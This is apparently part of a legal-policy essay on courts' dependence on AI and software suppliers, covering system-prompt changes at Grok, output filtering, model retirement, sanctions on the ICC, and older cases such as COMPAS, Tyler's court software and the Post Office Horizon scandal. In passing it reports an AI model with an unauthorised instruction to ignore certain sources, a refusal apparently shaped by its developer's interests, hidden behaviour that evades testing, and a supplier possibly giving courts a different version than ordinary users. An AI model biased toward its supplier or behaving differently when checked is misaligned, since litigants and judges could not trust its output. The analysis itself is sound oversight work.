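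Developers publish some of their training choices. In late 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, and published the list. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, accept that many of the principles are uncontroversial but are concerned that a company chose them. A court cannot tell from such a list how the model will treat a close dispute between a landlord and a tenant.

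Deliberately changing a model's behaviour can take little effort. According to Curl and colleagues, a few dozen examples can teach a newly trained model to follow instructions politely, and making one talk like a cowboy is just as easy. A slight tendency to read contracts in one company's favour would be much harder to notice than cowboy talk, and researchers have shown that models can contain hidden behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

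Changing a system prompt is quicker still, because nobody has to retrain the model. In early 2025, users of Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed this, saying that an employee had made the change without asking and that the company had reversed it. That May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the system prompt.

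Grok has a huge public audience, so its strange answers soon attracted attention. Far fewer people would notice strange answers from a research tool built for six judges and their attorneys. Ordinary instructions to such a tool could also affect a ruling. If a vendor tells the model to keep every memo under two pages, the model might leave out the last argument a borrower's lawyer made.

Small changes in retrieval ranking can matter. If the software passes ten passages to the model, a contrary case that slips from tenth place to eleventh is left out of the memo. Ho and Martin give an example based on public comments they asked Claude to analyse. A model might search for comments from "law professors" but not from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and so miss an objection that only the Sierra Club raised. They think Claude limited its searches to save money. If so, a routine cost-saving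 measure narrowed what the reader saw, although nobody was trying to affect the conclusion.

An output filter blocks or replaces certain answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, sells models that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests or criticism of President Xi Jinping. Curl and colleagues also found an apparent American example. OpenAI's o3-mini refused when they asked it for existing laws that could inspire a new one aimed narrowly at large technology companies like OpenAI. When they named Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

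That comparison is suggestive but informal. Models can answer the same question differently by chance, and Curl and colleagues report no repeated runs. The refusal could also have come from o3-mini's training instead of a separate filter. Either way, a judge would notice a refusal and could look elsewhere, but nothing in a confident list of laws would show that the Digital Markets Act had been left out. Filters could also distort court work without any commercial motive. Criminal courts handle graphic accounts of violence and sexual abuse, and a model tuned for the general public might soften a victim's evidence when it summarises the file.

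### When the model changes

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Scott Schlegel, a judge on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, called this a normal product change and also a reminder of how little courts control. According to his account in beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale*, a court can limit a tool's scope, approve its sources and test it for months, but someone else can still change the model it runs on. The same question might get a cautious answer one month and a materially different one the next, even if the court had not changed its own code.

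GPT-4.1's failure on Wyoming's accident rule, which GPT-4o had always applied correctly, supports him. Such a failure can happen without anyone at OpenAI having an opinion about Wyoming law.

Schlegel's example applies most directly to judges and staff who use ChatGPT itself. A court vendor usually gets its model through a separate business service, where an old version may stay available longer or change on a different date. The vendor can also switch to another developer's model on its own schedule. A court therefore cannot rely on news reports to know when its own tool has changed.

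Schlegel accepts courts' use of AI, but he wants them to know which model they are using and when it changes, to keep testing it on real court questions, and to be able to turn it off quickly. He says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that the stakes are higher than for lawyers' mistakes because when a judge misuses AI, "it becomes the law".

### Special treatment and private questions

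A supplier that can recognise a court's account could give it a different product. Ho and Martin compare this with Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, full of "phantom cars" that never arrived. This kept the officials from investigating the real service.

A supplier could easily recognise a court, since the court's name is on the contract and often in its users' email addresses. The supplier might have a respectable reason for treating the court differently, such as offering a more cautious version for legal work. But if a case depended on how an AI product behaves for ordinary customers, a judge who tried the court's version could be misled. A court could check for differences by sending identical questions through its own account and an ordinary one, repeating them often enough to allow for chance variation.

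Judges' questions to a model are useful to its supplier even if nobody changes the answers. Suppose an AI company is defending a lawsuit, and the judge asks the company's chatbot whether any case law supports a particular defence. Anyone at the company who could see that question would know what was worrying the judge. The company could then settle, or devote its next brief to that defence, without the other side knowing about the question. Ho and Martin warn against this use of a judge's prompt history. The risk also bears on whether a judge should step aside when a supplier is a party.

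Turning off the setting that lets a company train on a user's conversations does not solve the problem. Ho and Martin point out that the company may still keep the conversations to check for abuse or personalise the account, and may later change its terms. A court normally cannot see who has read the conversations, so it has to rely on the contract.

### Four sources of influence

At most of these points of control, influence can result from an accident, a profit motive, government pressure or one employee acting alone. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

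The best evidence is for unplanned drift, because researchers have measured how models' answers change between versions. Developers improve models mainly for their largest groups of customers, and an update that helps programmers could also change how a model reads a probate statute. Such changes might favour lenders in one county and borrowers in another. Nielsen and colleagues argue that even the screen design shapes how judges use an answer, so a new layout could also influence rulings.

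The argument that suppliers might influence rulings for commercial gain rests mostly on motive. AI developers are parties to lawsuits, including disputes over copyright in training data, and they would benefit if judges' research tools described the law in their favour. Curl and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model to favour Musk's companies in their many legal disputes, but the nearest thing they have to evidence from a product is the o3-mini refusal. Saving money is probably a more common commercial motive.

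A government can pressure a supplier through laws, contracts or threats of penalties. DeepSeek's model does not answer questions about Tiananmen, which shows that political restrictions can affect a model's answers. The American examples below concern access to technology, and nobody has shown that either changed what a model wrote for a judge.

Grok is the acknowledged example of insiders changing a chatbot's answers, although the public has only xAI's word that the employees acted without permission. Blaming an unnamed employee is convenient for a company, but the explanation is plausible. If true, it would give a court little reassurance, because it means one person could change a widely used product's political answers without approval.

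A court would struggle to tell these causes apart, because only the supplier's internal records would show why a sentence was in the system prompt. The same sentence could result from an engineer's careless wording, a sales team's request, an official's phone call or an employee's private project.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The best-documented case of a government affecting a court through its software supplier involves email, not AI. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague prosecutes war crimes and genocide. In November 2024, its judges issued arrest warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison.

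Khan then lost access to his court email. In *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, an Associated Press report, Quell (2025) cites court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to a request for comment, and a spokesperson for Khan and the court declined to comment.

About two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". It added that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

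Both accounts could be true if Microsoft kept serving the court while one man lost his account. In its statement, Microsoft did not say who had disconnected him. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in June that Microsoft had suspended the account, had described this as a decision made in consultation with the court, and had since changed its policy.

Microsoft went further in February 2026, when Hugh Milward, one of its vice-presidents, told British MPs that ending Khan's access was the ICC's decision, not Microsoft's (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). An MP replied that Microsoft had cut Khan off because it had to follow the sanctions. "We did," Milward answered, then explained that the court can switch its own users on and off. He may have meant that Microsoft cut Khan off to comply with the sanctions, or only that it had to comply with them.

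Everyone agrees that Khan lost his account after the sanctions and that Microsoft took part in the discussions, but they disagree about who made the decision. Even if the court did, it decided under the threat of American penalties against its supplier, so its consent is weak evidence that it was free to refuse.

Quell reports that contractors and non-governmental organisations also cut back their work with the court for fear of becoming targets themselves. A lawyer for one of the court's prosecutors said that an investigation into atrocities in Sudan, which had nothing to do with Israel, had stopped. Later rounds of sanctions targeted judges directly. Newsday counted nine sanctioned staff members, six of them judges. One of those judges, Kimberly Prost, had lost access to her credit cards.

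In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package backed by Germany's interior ministry, according to The Stack. The court confirmed the plan, as Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform* notes. By 25 September 2026, it had stopped using Microsoft's software as part of its preparations for further sanctions, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

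European suppliers were vulnerable too. That same month, the Dutch company ProcoliX, which provides cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, attributes such withdrawals to fear of American sanctions. A supplier's nationality matters less if the supplier needs American customers, banks or technology.

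The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself on 9 October 2026. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, also announced a licence for certain transactions in telecommunications and business software. Anderson (2026) writes in *US sanctions against the ICC* that the court and its supporters received a six-month ultimatum. The licence may spare the court an abrupt loss of service, but the US government still decides which American software the court can keep using and can withdraw its permission.

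The sanctions disrupted the work of the people who investigate and decide cases, but none of this shows that the sanctions changed a ruling. Such disruption is a cruder form of pressure than altering a model's answers. If a court relied on an American model for research and drafts, however, sanctions could cut off that essential service too.

### Anthropic and the US government

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 began over how the Defense Department could use the company's models. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials said they did not intend to use the models for either purpose, but that a private supplier should not limit lawful military operations.

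In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views, and the government defended the measures on national security grounds. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked them. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case.

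Trump's instruction was aimed at the executive branch, which does not include the federal courts. It could still have affected judges indirectly. A court vendor that uses Anthropic's models and also sells to federal agencies might stop using those models to protect its agency sales. Judges would then receive answers from another model, perhaps without knowing why. There is no public evidence that this happened to a court product.

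Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that suppliers do not always give in to their governments, even at considerable commercial risk. But a company willing to refuse the Defense Department could also refuse a court, for example by forbidding the use of its model in sentencing, a restriction that judges might welcome but would not have chosen themselves.

### How many rulings it takes to notice

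Courts would notice the same day if a supplier or government withdrew a model, but a small change in the model's recommendations could go undetected for years. Whether anyone notices the change depends largely on how many decisions they can compare.

Suppose that judges grant half of a certain kind of motion. After an update, the rate rises to 52 per cent. Let p₁ be the old rate and p₂ the new one. The number of decisions needed on each side of the update is approximately

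n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size. With rates of 0.50 and 0.52, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 decisions before the update and 9,800 after it.

To detect the shift reliably, a judge who decides 200 of these motions a year would need 49 years of decisions from before it and 49 from after. With one year of each, the judge would have about a 7 per cent chance of detecting it, barely above the false-alarm rate. A court system with 200 such judges decides 40,000 motions a year, so it could collect enough decisions in about three months on each side. The shift would add about 800 grants a year across that system, or four per judge.

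This calculation is optimistic because it treats the decisions as independent. If motions come in groups of 20 that raise similar issues, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the required number nearly doubles, to about 19,000 on each side. A court that tested 20 kinds of motion would also expect one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

A real change in the grant rate could have a cause other than the model, such as a new precedent, a busy law firm or a different mix of cases. The court could get better evidence by introducing the update in some courthouses before others and comparing their grant rates over the same months.

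A court would need fewer files if it gave the same ones to the old and new versions. Suppose that the new version changes 3 per cent of recommendations from deny to grant and 1 per cent from grant to deny. The net change is again two percentage points, but about 780 past motions would be enough to detect it, because the court can compare both versions' answers to each file. Random variation in the answers would raise that number. The court would also need the old version's answers, either saved from earlier use or collected before the supplier retired that version.

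Neither method is good at finding favouritism towards one company. If the success rate of a company with 40 cases a year in a court system rose from 50 to 70 per cent, the overall grant rate would barely move. To detect the change in the company's own results, the court would need about 90 cases from before it and 90 from after, more than two years' worth in each period. For this kind of bias, a court would do better to swap the parties' names in test files and see whether the recommendations change.

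### Why suppliers may leave rulings alone

A supplier caught steering rulings would also lose business from other customers who need to trust it. For a large AI developer, even the Los Angeles contract is trivial compared with that business. Milward made a similar argument to the British MPs about cutting off service, telling them that if Microsoft did so willingly, "we would not have a business for very long".

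His argument is strongest for conduct that customers can see. Reputation does less to deter a two-point shift that nobody is likely to detect, and a single lawsuit can be worth billions to a developer. Reputation is an even weaker deterrent when a government gives the orders. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, told Milward that Washington had "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else".

Microsoft has tried to answer that concern with legal commitments. Fortune reports that the company has promised to fight any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. Milward also told the Business and Trade Committee about a version of Microsoft's cloud software that can run for a time while disconnected. Both would help if a government tried to shut down a whole service. It is less clear whether the promise covers a case like Khan's, in which one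 sanctioned official was disconnected.

Competition should also restrain developers, since court vendors can move work from one to another. This protects courts if a developer's answers become visibly worse or its prices rise too far, but it does little about a bias that the vendor has not noticed. Sanctions can also bind every American supplier at once, and ProcoliX's withdrawal suggests that some foreign competitors will withdraw too.

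Outside researchers and users are another check. They quickly found Grok's hidden instruction, and the company reversed it. But they usually test public versions of models, and a court's version may have a different system prompt, database and filter. The court would need to let them test its version, preferably without telling the supplier which questions were tests.

A judge can also read the briefs and reject a model's draft. Judges already take advice from law clerks and consult privately published dictionaries, and few people say they give up their independence by doing so. Curl and colleagues reply that judges choose and employ their clerks, whereas a company can alter a model at any time. Dictionary editors also define words without knowing about the dispute, but a judge can ask a model which side's reading is better. Their argument is strongest for the ordinary meaning of words, where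 the judge may have no more reliable source to check the model's answer against. It is weaker for a filing deadline, which a careful judge can look up. Curl and colleagues do support using AI to gather historical sources.

No publicly known case proves that a supplier has used a model to steer a court's rulings. This is evidence against blatant manipulation, because losing parties have a strong motive to look for it and their lawyers have already exposed invented cases and quotations. It is much weaker evidence against small shifts, because detecting one would require thousands of comparable decisions and a record of which version of the model the judges used in each.

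## What earlier court technology shows about dependence on few suppliers

Courts depended on private suppliers long before they had language models. They bought software to manage cases, formulas to score defendants and databases to search for precedents, and they accepted evidence from computer systems that nobody in the courtroom could examine. When some of these systems failed, lawsuits and inquiries documented what happened in real cases, who noticed and how long the correction took. Little evidence of this kind exists yet for AI models.

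### One company's software in most state courts

Courts use case-management software to keep records, accept filings, schedule hearings, take payments and track whether defendants have posted bond. The main American supplier is Tyler Technologies. Todd Venook examines the company's role in *Enterprise Justice*, an article for the Yale Law Journal. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the article at length.

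Tyler Technologies keeps the records for a large part of the country's courts, though figures for its reach differ. Byers, introducing Tyler's platform to Kentucky's lawyers, writes that the company serves 21 other statewide court systems and 14 of the country's 20 largest courts, and that its software reaches more than 55 per cent of the US population. Tyler's marketing page *Let Our Experience Lead to Your Success* gives smaller figures, with 14 statewide installations and more than 100 million people. The totals probably cover different products or dates.

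Courts often buy many Tyler products together. The Idaho Supreme Court (2019) reports that before 2013 the state's courts kept their data in 45 separate systems, which they replaced with a set of Tyler products for case records, finances, electronic filing, online forms, supervision of offenders and appeals. Buying this way creates a risk of vendor lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the buyer cannot credibly threaten to leave. Venook also argues that bundling holds back competitors. Tyler combines its dominant case-management software with products such as online dispute resolution. The added products that earn little stay underdeveloped, but rivals still struggle to sell better ones to courts that already have Tyler's.

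His other main concern is that court policies converge. Each court signs its own contract, but Tyler sits at the centre of what Venook calls a "hub-and-spoke policy replication mechanism". If the electronic filing screen requires information that a state's rules make optional, every litigant in that state has to supply it, and so do litigants in other states that bought the same screen, although no judge or legislature decided that they should. States also lose the chance to learn from one another's experiments.

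The review counters that courts often need uniformity. Some state experiments fail, and software companies will invest in good filing tools only if they can sell them in many states. The reviewer's centre at Stanford started a project in 2021 partly to make state filing systems more alike. Idaho's courts wanted the same forms and procedures everywhere so that people would be treated consistently. A Kentucky lawyer with a case in Indiana can now file it through a familiar system.

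Many of these benefits come from a common format, which does not require a common supplier. If courts published one format for electronic filings, several companies could build products that read it. A court that relies on one company's private format for uniformity finds it harder to leave that company.

### People who stayed in jail

Shelby County, Tennessee, switched to Tyler's Odyssey software in autumn 2016. According to Courthouse News, police arrested a man named Brown on 6 November and a judge dismissed the charges the next day. He and two others sued, saying the jail had held them for days after it should have released them. They claimed the county had ignored "dire warnings" about the new system. Daily Memphian's *Settlement would pay millions to those wrongfully jailed in software rollout* (2021) reports that the county "lost" potentially thousands of people in the court system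 during the launch.

In *Turnage v. Oldham* (2018), the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee refused Tyler's request to dismiss the claim against it. The court reasoned that the company could have foreseen that careless design or installation would keep people in jail too long. Courts assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the decision meant only that Tyler might be liable. County commissioners later approved a $2.45 million settlement (Dries, *County Commission approves $2.45M settlement in jail tracking glitch lawsuit*), and the judge gave the class settlement final approval in December 2021, five years after the detentions. Because the case ended without a trial, no court decided how much of the fault lay in the software and how much in the county's rollout.

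The system seems to have worked better afterwards. In Tyler Technologies' *Shelby County, TN, Improved Data Integrity and Efficiency with Odyssey*, the county's criminal court clerk praises the transparency of having all the information in one place. Tyler chose the interview, but the praise is compatible with the lawsuit, since software can fail badly at launch and improve a court's records later.

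North Carolina's new digital court system led to a similar class action over wrongful arrests and extra time in jail. Tyler Technologies (2024) argued against letting the plaintiffs sue as a group, because each claim would need its own "mini-trial" about the circumstances of the arrest. In April 2025, the court refused to let Tyler leave the case early, according to Law360's *CHAPLIN et al v. ROWE et al*. Later that month the company told the court that its system "works as designed" and that a mere vendor is not responsible for how customers use its product. The plaintiffs complained that the defence had produced "virtually nothing" in five months of pre-trial disclosure and then sent hundreds of thousands of documents at the last moment.

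Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared system makes a pattern of errors easier to trace. This is only partly reassuring, because a single installation can affect thousands of people in one week, and each of them may have to prove separately what it did to them. The supplier can blame the county's staff, while the county can blame the software. Venook also asks whether a company doing a court's work might share some of the government's immunity from lawsuits.

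### A secret formula at sentencing

Northpointe, now called equivant, designed the risk assessment tool COMPAS to help corrections officials place and supervise offenders. The tool uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risks of pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Different parts of Wisconsin used different tools until 2012, when the state's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for the whole state. The scores then began to appear in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

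The best-known challenge to the use of COMPAS came from Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. The trial judge cited that rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. His two sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in prison.

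Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the answers. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) notes that private companies develop nearly all criminal justice software and often refuse to reveal how it works. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. If that number had been wrong, he could have corrected it, but he could not have worked out whether the correction would lower his score. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

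In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may consider the scores alongside other evidence, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Loomis lost largely because the trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

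The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to include four warnings for judges: the developer keeps the weights secret, no study had yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

A judge who reads the warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction for the defendant. Wisconsin had used COMPAS statewide for four years without completing a local study. Evidence from other states was mixed. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the department's inmates. A 2010 report for the same department called COMPAS reliable, although its score for violence missed the conventional standard of accuracy. The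 justices wrote that they could not evaluate this research.

After the ruling, Wisconsin's judges had better information about the tool's limits, but Northpointe kept its scoring method secret and remained the statewide supplier. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) emphasised the new warnings, while equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* focused on the state being able to keep using the product.

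### Two measures of fairness

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, had published its own analysis of COMPAS two months before the ruling. Its reporters did not have the formula, so they collected the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was later charged with another crime. They concluded that the tool treated Black defendants unfairly. Northpointe replied that it was fair because Black and white defendants rated higher risk were charged again at nearly the same rate. The percentages below cover the two years after each score, and "higher risk" includes medium and high ratings.

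| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51 | 39 |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45 | 23 |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28 | 48 |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63 | 59 |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows and Northpointe on the last one. Both sets of figures are correct, and the first row explains most of the conflict between them. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of those reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk, and v the share of people rated higher risk who go on to reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates higher risk is then

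f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t.

In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags tpN people. They make up a share v of everyone it flags, so it also flags tpN(1 − v)/v people who do not reoffend. Dividing that number by (1 − p)N, the total number of people who do not reoffend, gives the formula.

Suppose a tool flagged 60 per cent of reoffenders among both Black and white defendants, and 60 per cent of the people it flagged in each group went on to reoffend. With the reoffending rates from Broward County, it would wrongly flag about 42 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and about 26 per cent of the white defendants who did not. An imperfect tool cannot make all of these rates equal when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest, so part of the difference may come from policing.

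Someone therefore has to make a value judgment about which kind of equality matters more. When Wisconsin bought one tool for the whole state, its judges received scores that already reflected one such judgment. They could override a score, as judges often do, but they could not see how the tool would have rated the same defendant under a different standard.

### A formula that anyone can check

By contrast, the Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold foundation developed for decisions about release before trial, has a published scoring table. It assigns points based on nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, and needs no interview.

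Because its scoring rules are published, a defense lawyer can calculate how an error changes a defendant's score, which Loomis's lawyer could not do. In the score for the risk of missing court, a defendant gets one point for having another charge pending at the time of arrest, one for any earlier conviction, two for a single missed court date in the past two years or four for more than one, and one for any older missed date. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed date has four points, which the table converts to 4 on a six-point scale. If the lawyer proves that the missed date was a clerk's mistake, the total drops to two points and the score to 3.

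The comparison has limits, because the Public Safety Assessment informs decisions before trial and Loomis was challenging a sentence. Publication lets courts test the tool without relying on the developer. A county can calculate the scores for its own past cases and compare them with what happened, and a critic can propose a different weight and show the effect. But publication doesn't reduce concentration. Many places use the same nine facts and the same points, so a badly chosen weight would affect all of them. Publication also doesn't settle the argument about fairness, since the formula for f applies to open tools too.

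### The same search on six databases

Legal databases shaped what judges read well before AI assistants wrote summaries. A search can match thousands of cases, and the supplier's ranking determines which ones appear first. In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, Mart (2017) tested how much the choice of supplier affected the results. She and her assistants ran 50 searches on Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext, and compared the first ten results. They limited each search to published cases from the same court, so the documents searched were nearly identical across the six databases.

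On average, 40 per cent of the cases appeared on only one database's list, and about 7 per cent appeared on all six. Summarizing Mart's results, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) reports that 72 per cent of the cases appeared on only one list when the two largest suppliers, Lexis and Westlaw, were compared alone.

A search engine can return different cases from its competitors because many of its results are irrelevant. Mart judged 67 per cent of Westlaw's cases relevant, 57 per cent of Lexis's and about 40 per cent for each of the four newer services. In an earlier trial with one search on four databases, 28 of the 40 results appeared on only one list, and 16 of those 28 were relevant. A researcher who used a second database would still have found relevant cases that the first had ranked lower, but fewer than the raw overlap suggests. Many researchers also read past the tenth result,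 and judges receive cases from the parties' briefs as well as from their own searches.

Mart ran the same trial search in 2013 and 2016, and half of the 40 results had changed. Seven of Lexis's results were new, though all seven cases had been in its database in 2013. All ten of Fastcase's results were new, and eight of them had been available in 2013. Google Scholar returned the same ten in a different order. A judge who repeated an old search would have seen a different selection of cases because engineers had adjusted a ranking, and nothing on the screen would have explained the change.

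Suppliers generally treat these rankings as trade secrets. Fastcase was a partial exception, since it began to let users see and adjust the weight of some factors. To show how much a small change can matter, Mart cites Amazon, where a technician changed one label from "false" to "true" and 57,000 books disappeared from search results. Authors noticed because their own books had vanished, but a lawyer researching an unfamiliar point of law doesn't know which cases should appear.

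Mart asked suppliers to disclose more about how their rankings work and advised researchers to search more than one database. That advice has become harder to follow with the same six databases because LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017 and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, later bought Casetext, the company that created CoCounsel.

### The Post Office's accounting system

The most damaging example involves evidence that one side brought to court. The British Post Office required the subpostmasters who ran its local branches to use Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, whose faults made money appear to be missing. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's records. Other accounts give 900 as the number prosecuted.

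The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares this with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of which also came after Horizon was first used in 1996. Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Only someone who added up cases from across the country could see that increase, because each court saw one person with a shortfall and a computer record that appeared to prove it.

A change in the law had made such records easier to use in court. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. The Post Office was among those who wanted this changed, and in 1997 the Law Commission recommended repeal. After the repeal took effect in 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster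 who wanted to challenge Horizon therefore needed evidence of its faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

It is less certain how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on a journalist's blog, says that to the writer's knowledge nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. It may still have affected how lawyers prepared their cases and what judges expected the defence to prove. But a different rule would have helped the defendants much less if they still could not get the system's error records.

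In 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions with a single statute. This remedied a shared error collectively, without the separate trial for each person that Tyler wants in North Carolina. The statute did not cover about 100 subpostmasters whom the government's benefits department had prosecuted separately, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that reviews of those cases were still moving slowly. It also did not cover the cases, fewer than 30, involving Capture, an older Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. The first of these was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing it.

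The presumption of reliability outlasted the convictions. In January 2025 the UK government opened a consultation on changing it, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed that April. The presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have removed it. In that debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron acknowledged the minister's main worry, that computers are now everywhere and almost any case could involve a challenge to one. She replied that trusting their output by default makes even less sense when AI systems invent information.

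Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister wanted to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead of a statute. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026) records that, in the same debate, he described the minister's own comparison with other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that the criminal courts in these countries had not ground to a halt.

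Courts' own systems can also lose evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a software bug at the courts service for England and Wales that overwrote evidence or made it disappear or seem to disappear, and reports a cover-up.

### What carries over to language models

Litigants face almost the same difficulty getting records from AI vendors as they did from earlier suppliers. Loomis could not see the weights, the subpostmasters could not get Horizon's error records, and the North Carolina plaintiffs waited months for documents. A borrower who suspects that an AI tool misread a deadline would need the system prompt, the documents its search returned and the model version, all of which the vendor could call trade secrets.

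Publishing the formula works well for the Public Safety Assessment because a lawyer can add up nine facts by hand. It would achieve much less for a language model, since a lawyer could not tell from the billions of parameters in an open-weight model why it counted the deadline from the lender's write-off. The closest equivalent is letting the lawyer rerun the question on the same version of the model, with the same instructions and documents, and change one fact at a time.

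Tests of language models also go out of date faster than tests of COMPAS. COMPAS gives the same score for the same answers until its developer revises it, so a study of several thousand past cases can remain useful for years. Wisconsin had not completed its study of COMPAS after four years, and a language model's developer may retire a version before a study that long is finished.

ProPublica could audit a secret tool from outside because every score was a number that reporters could compare with a later event. The same method would work if a court used a model to recommend granting or denying petitions and kept the recommendations. It would work less well for research memos, because no later event proves a summary of the law wrong. In Shelby County, the judge had already decided that Brown should go free, and anyone who compared the court's order with the jail's records could see the error.

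Mart's findings apply only to the retrieval step, because two legal publishers that rank cases differently may still send those cases to the same developer's model.

None of these histories shows a supplier deliberately steering a judge's decision. Horizon comes closest to capture, because the Post Office had an interest in the prosecutions and controlled much of the evidence about its own system's faults. The subpostmasters knew that the case against them depended on Horizon, and Loomis's lawyer could read the report to which his COMPAS scores were attached. But a litigant whose judge relied on an AI research memo may never learn that the memo existed.

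## What the law of judicial independence says about reliance on suppliers

A litigant who does learn about such a memo could argue that the judge was not independent. The rules on judicial independence developed mainly in response to kings, ministers and politicians who wanted judges to decide cases a certain way. Several are broad enough to cover a software company, but most still assume that somebody pressured the judge and that a court can find out who.

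### What the rules protect

Judicial independence protects a court as an institution, for example by keeping ministers from choosing which judge hears a case. It protects individual judges through secure tenure and pay, so that nobody can punish them for an unpopular ruling. It also protects judges from one another. A court president who tells a colleague how to decide a case violates that colleague's internal independence.

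| Source | Where it applies | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| UN Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary | Worldwide, not binding | Could improper influence of any kind, direct or indirect, affect the decision? |
| Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct | Worldwide, not binding | Does the judge decide from their own view of the facts and law, free of outsiders and colleagues? |
| Article 6, European Convention on Human Rights | 46 European states | Do appointments, terms of office and safeguards against outside pressure make the court independent, and does it appear so? |
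| Article 19, Treaty on European Union | 27 EU states | Do the rules exclude both instructions and indirect influence that could steer a judge? |
| Article III, US Constitution | Federal judges with life tenure | Has another branch threatened judges' tenure or pay, or taken over their work? |
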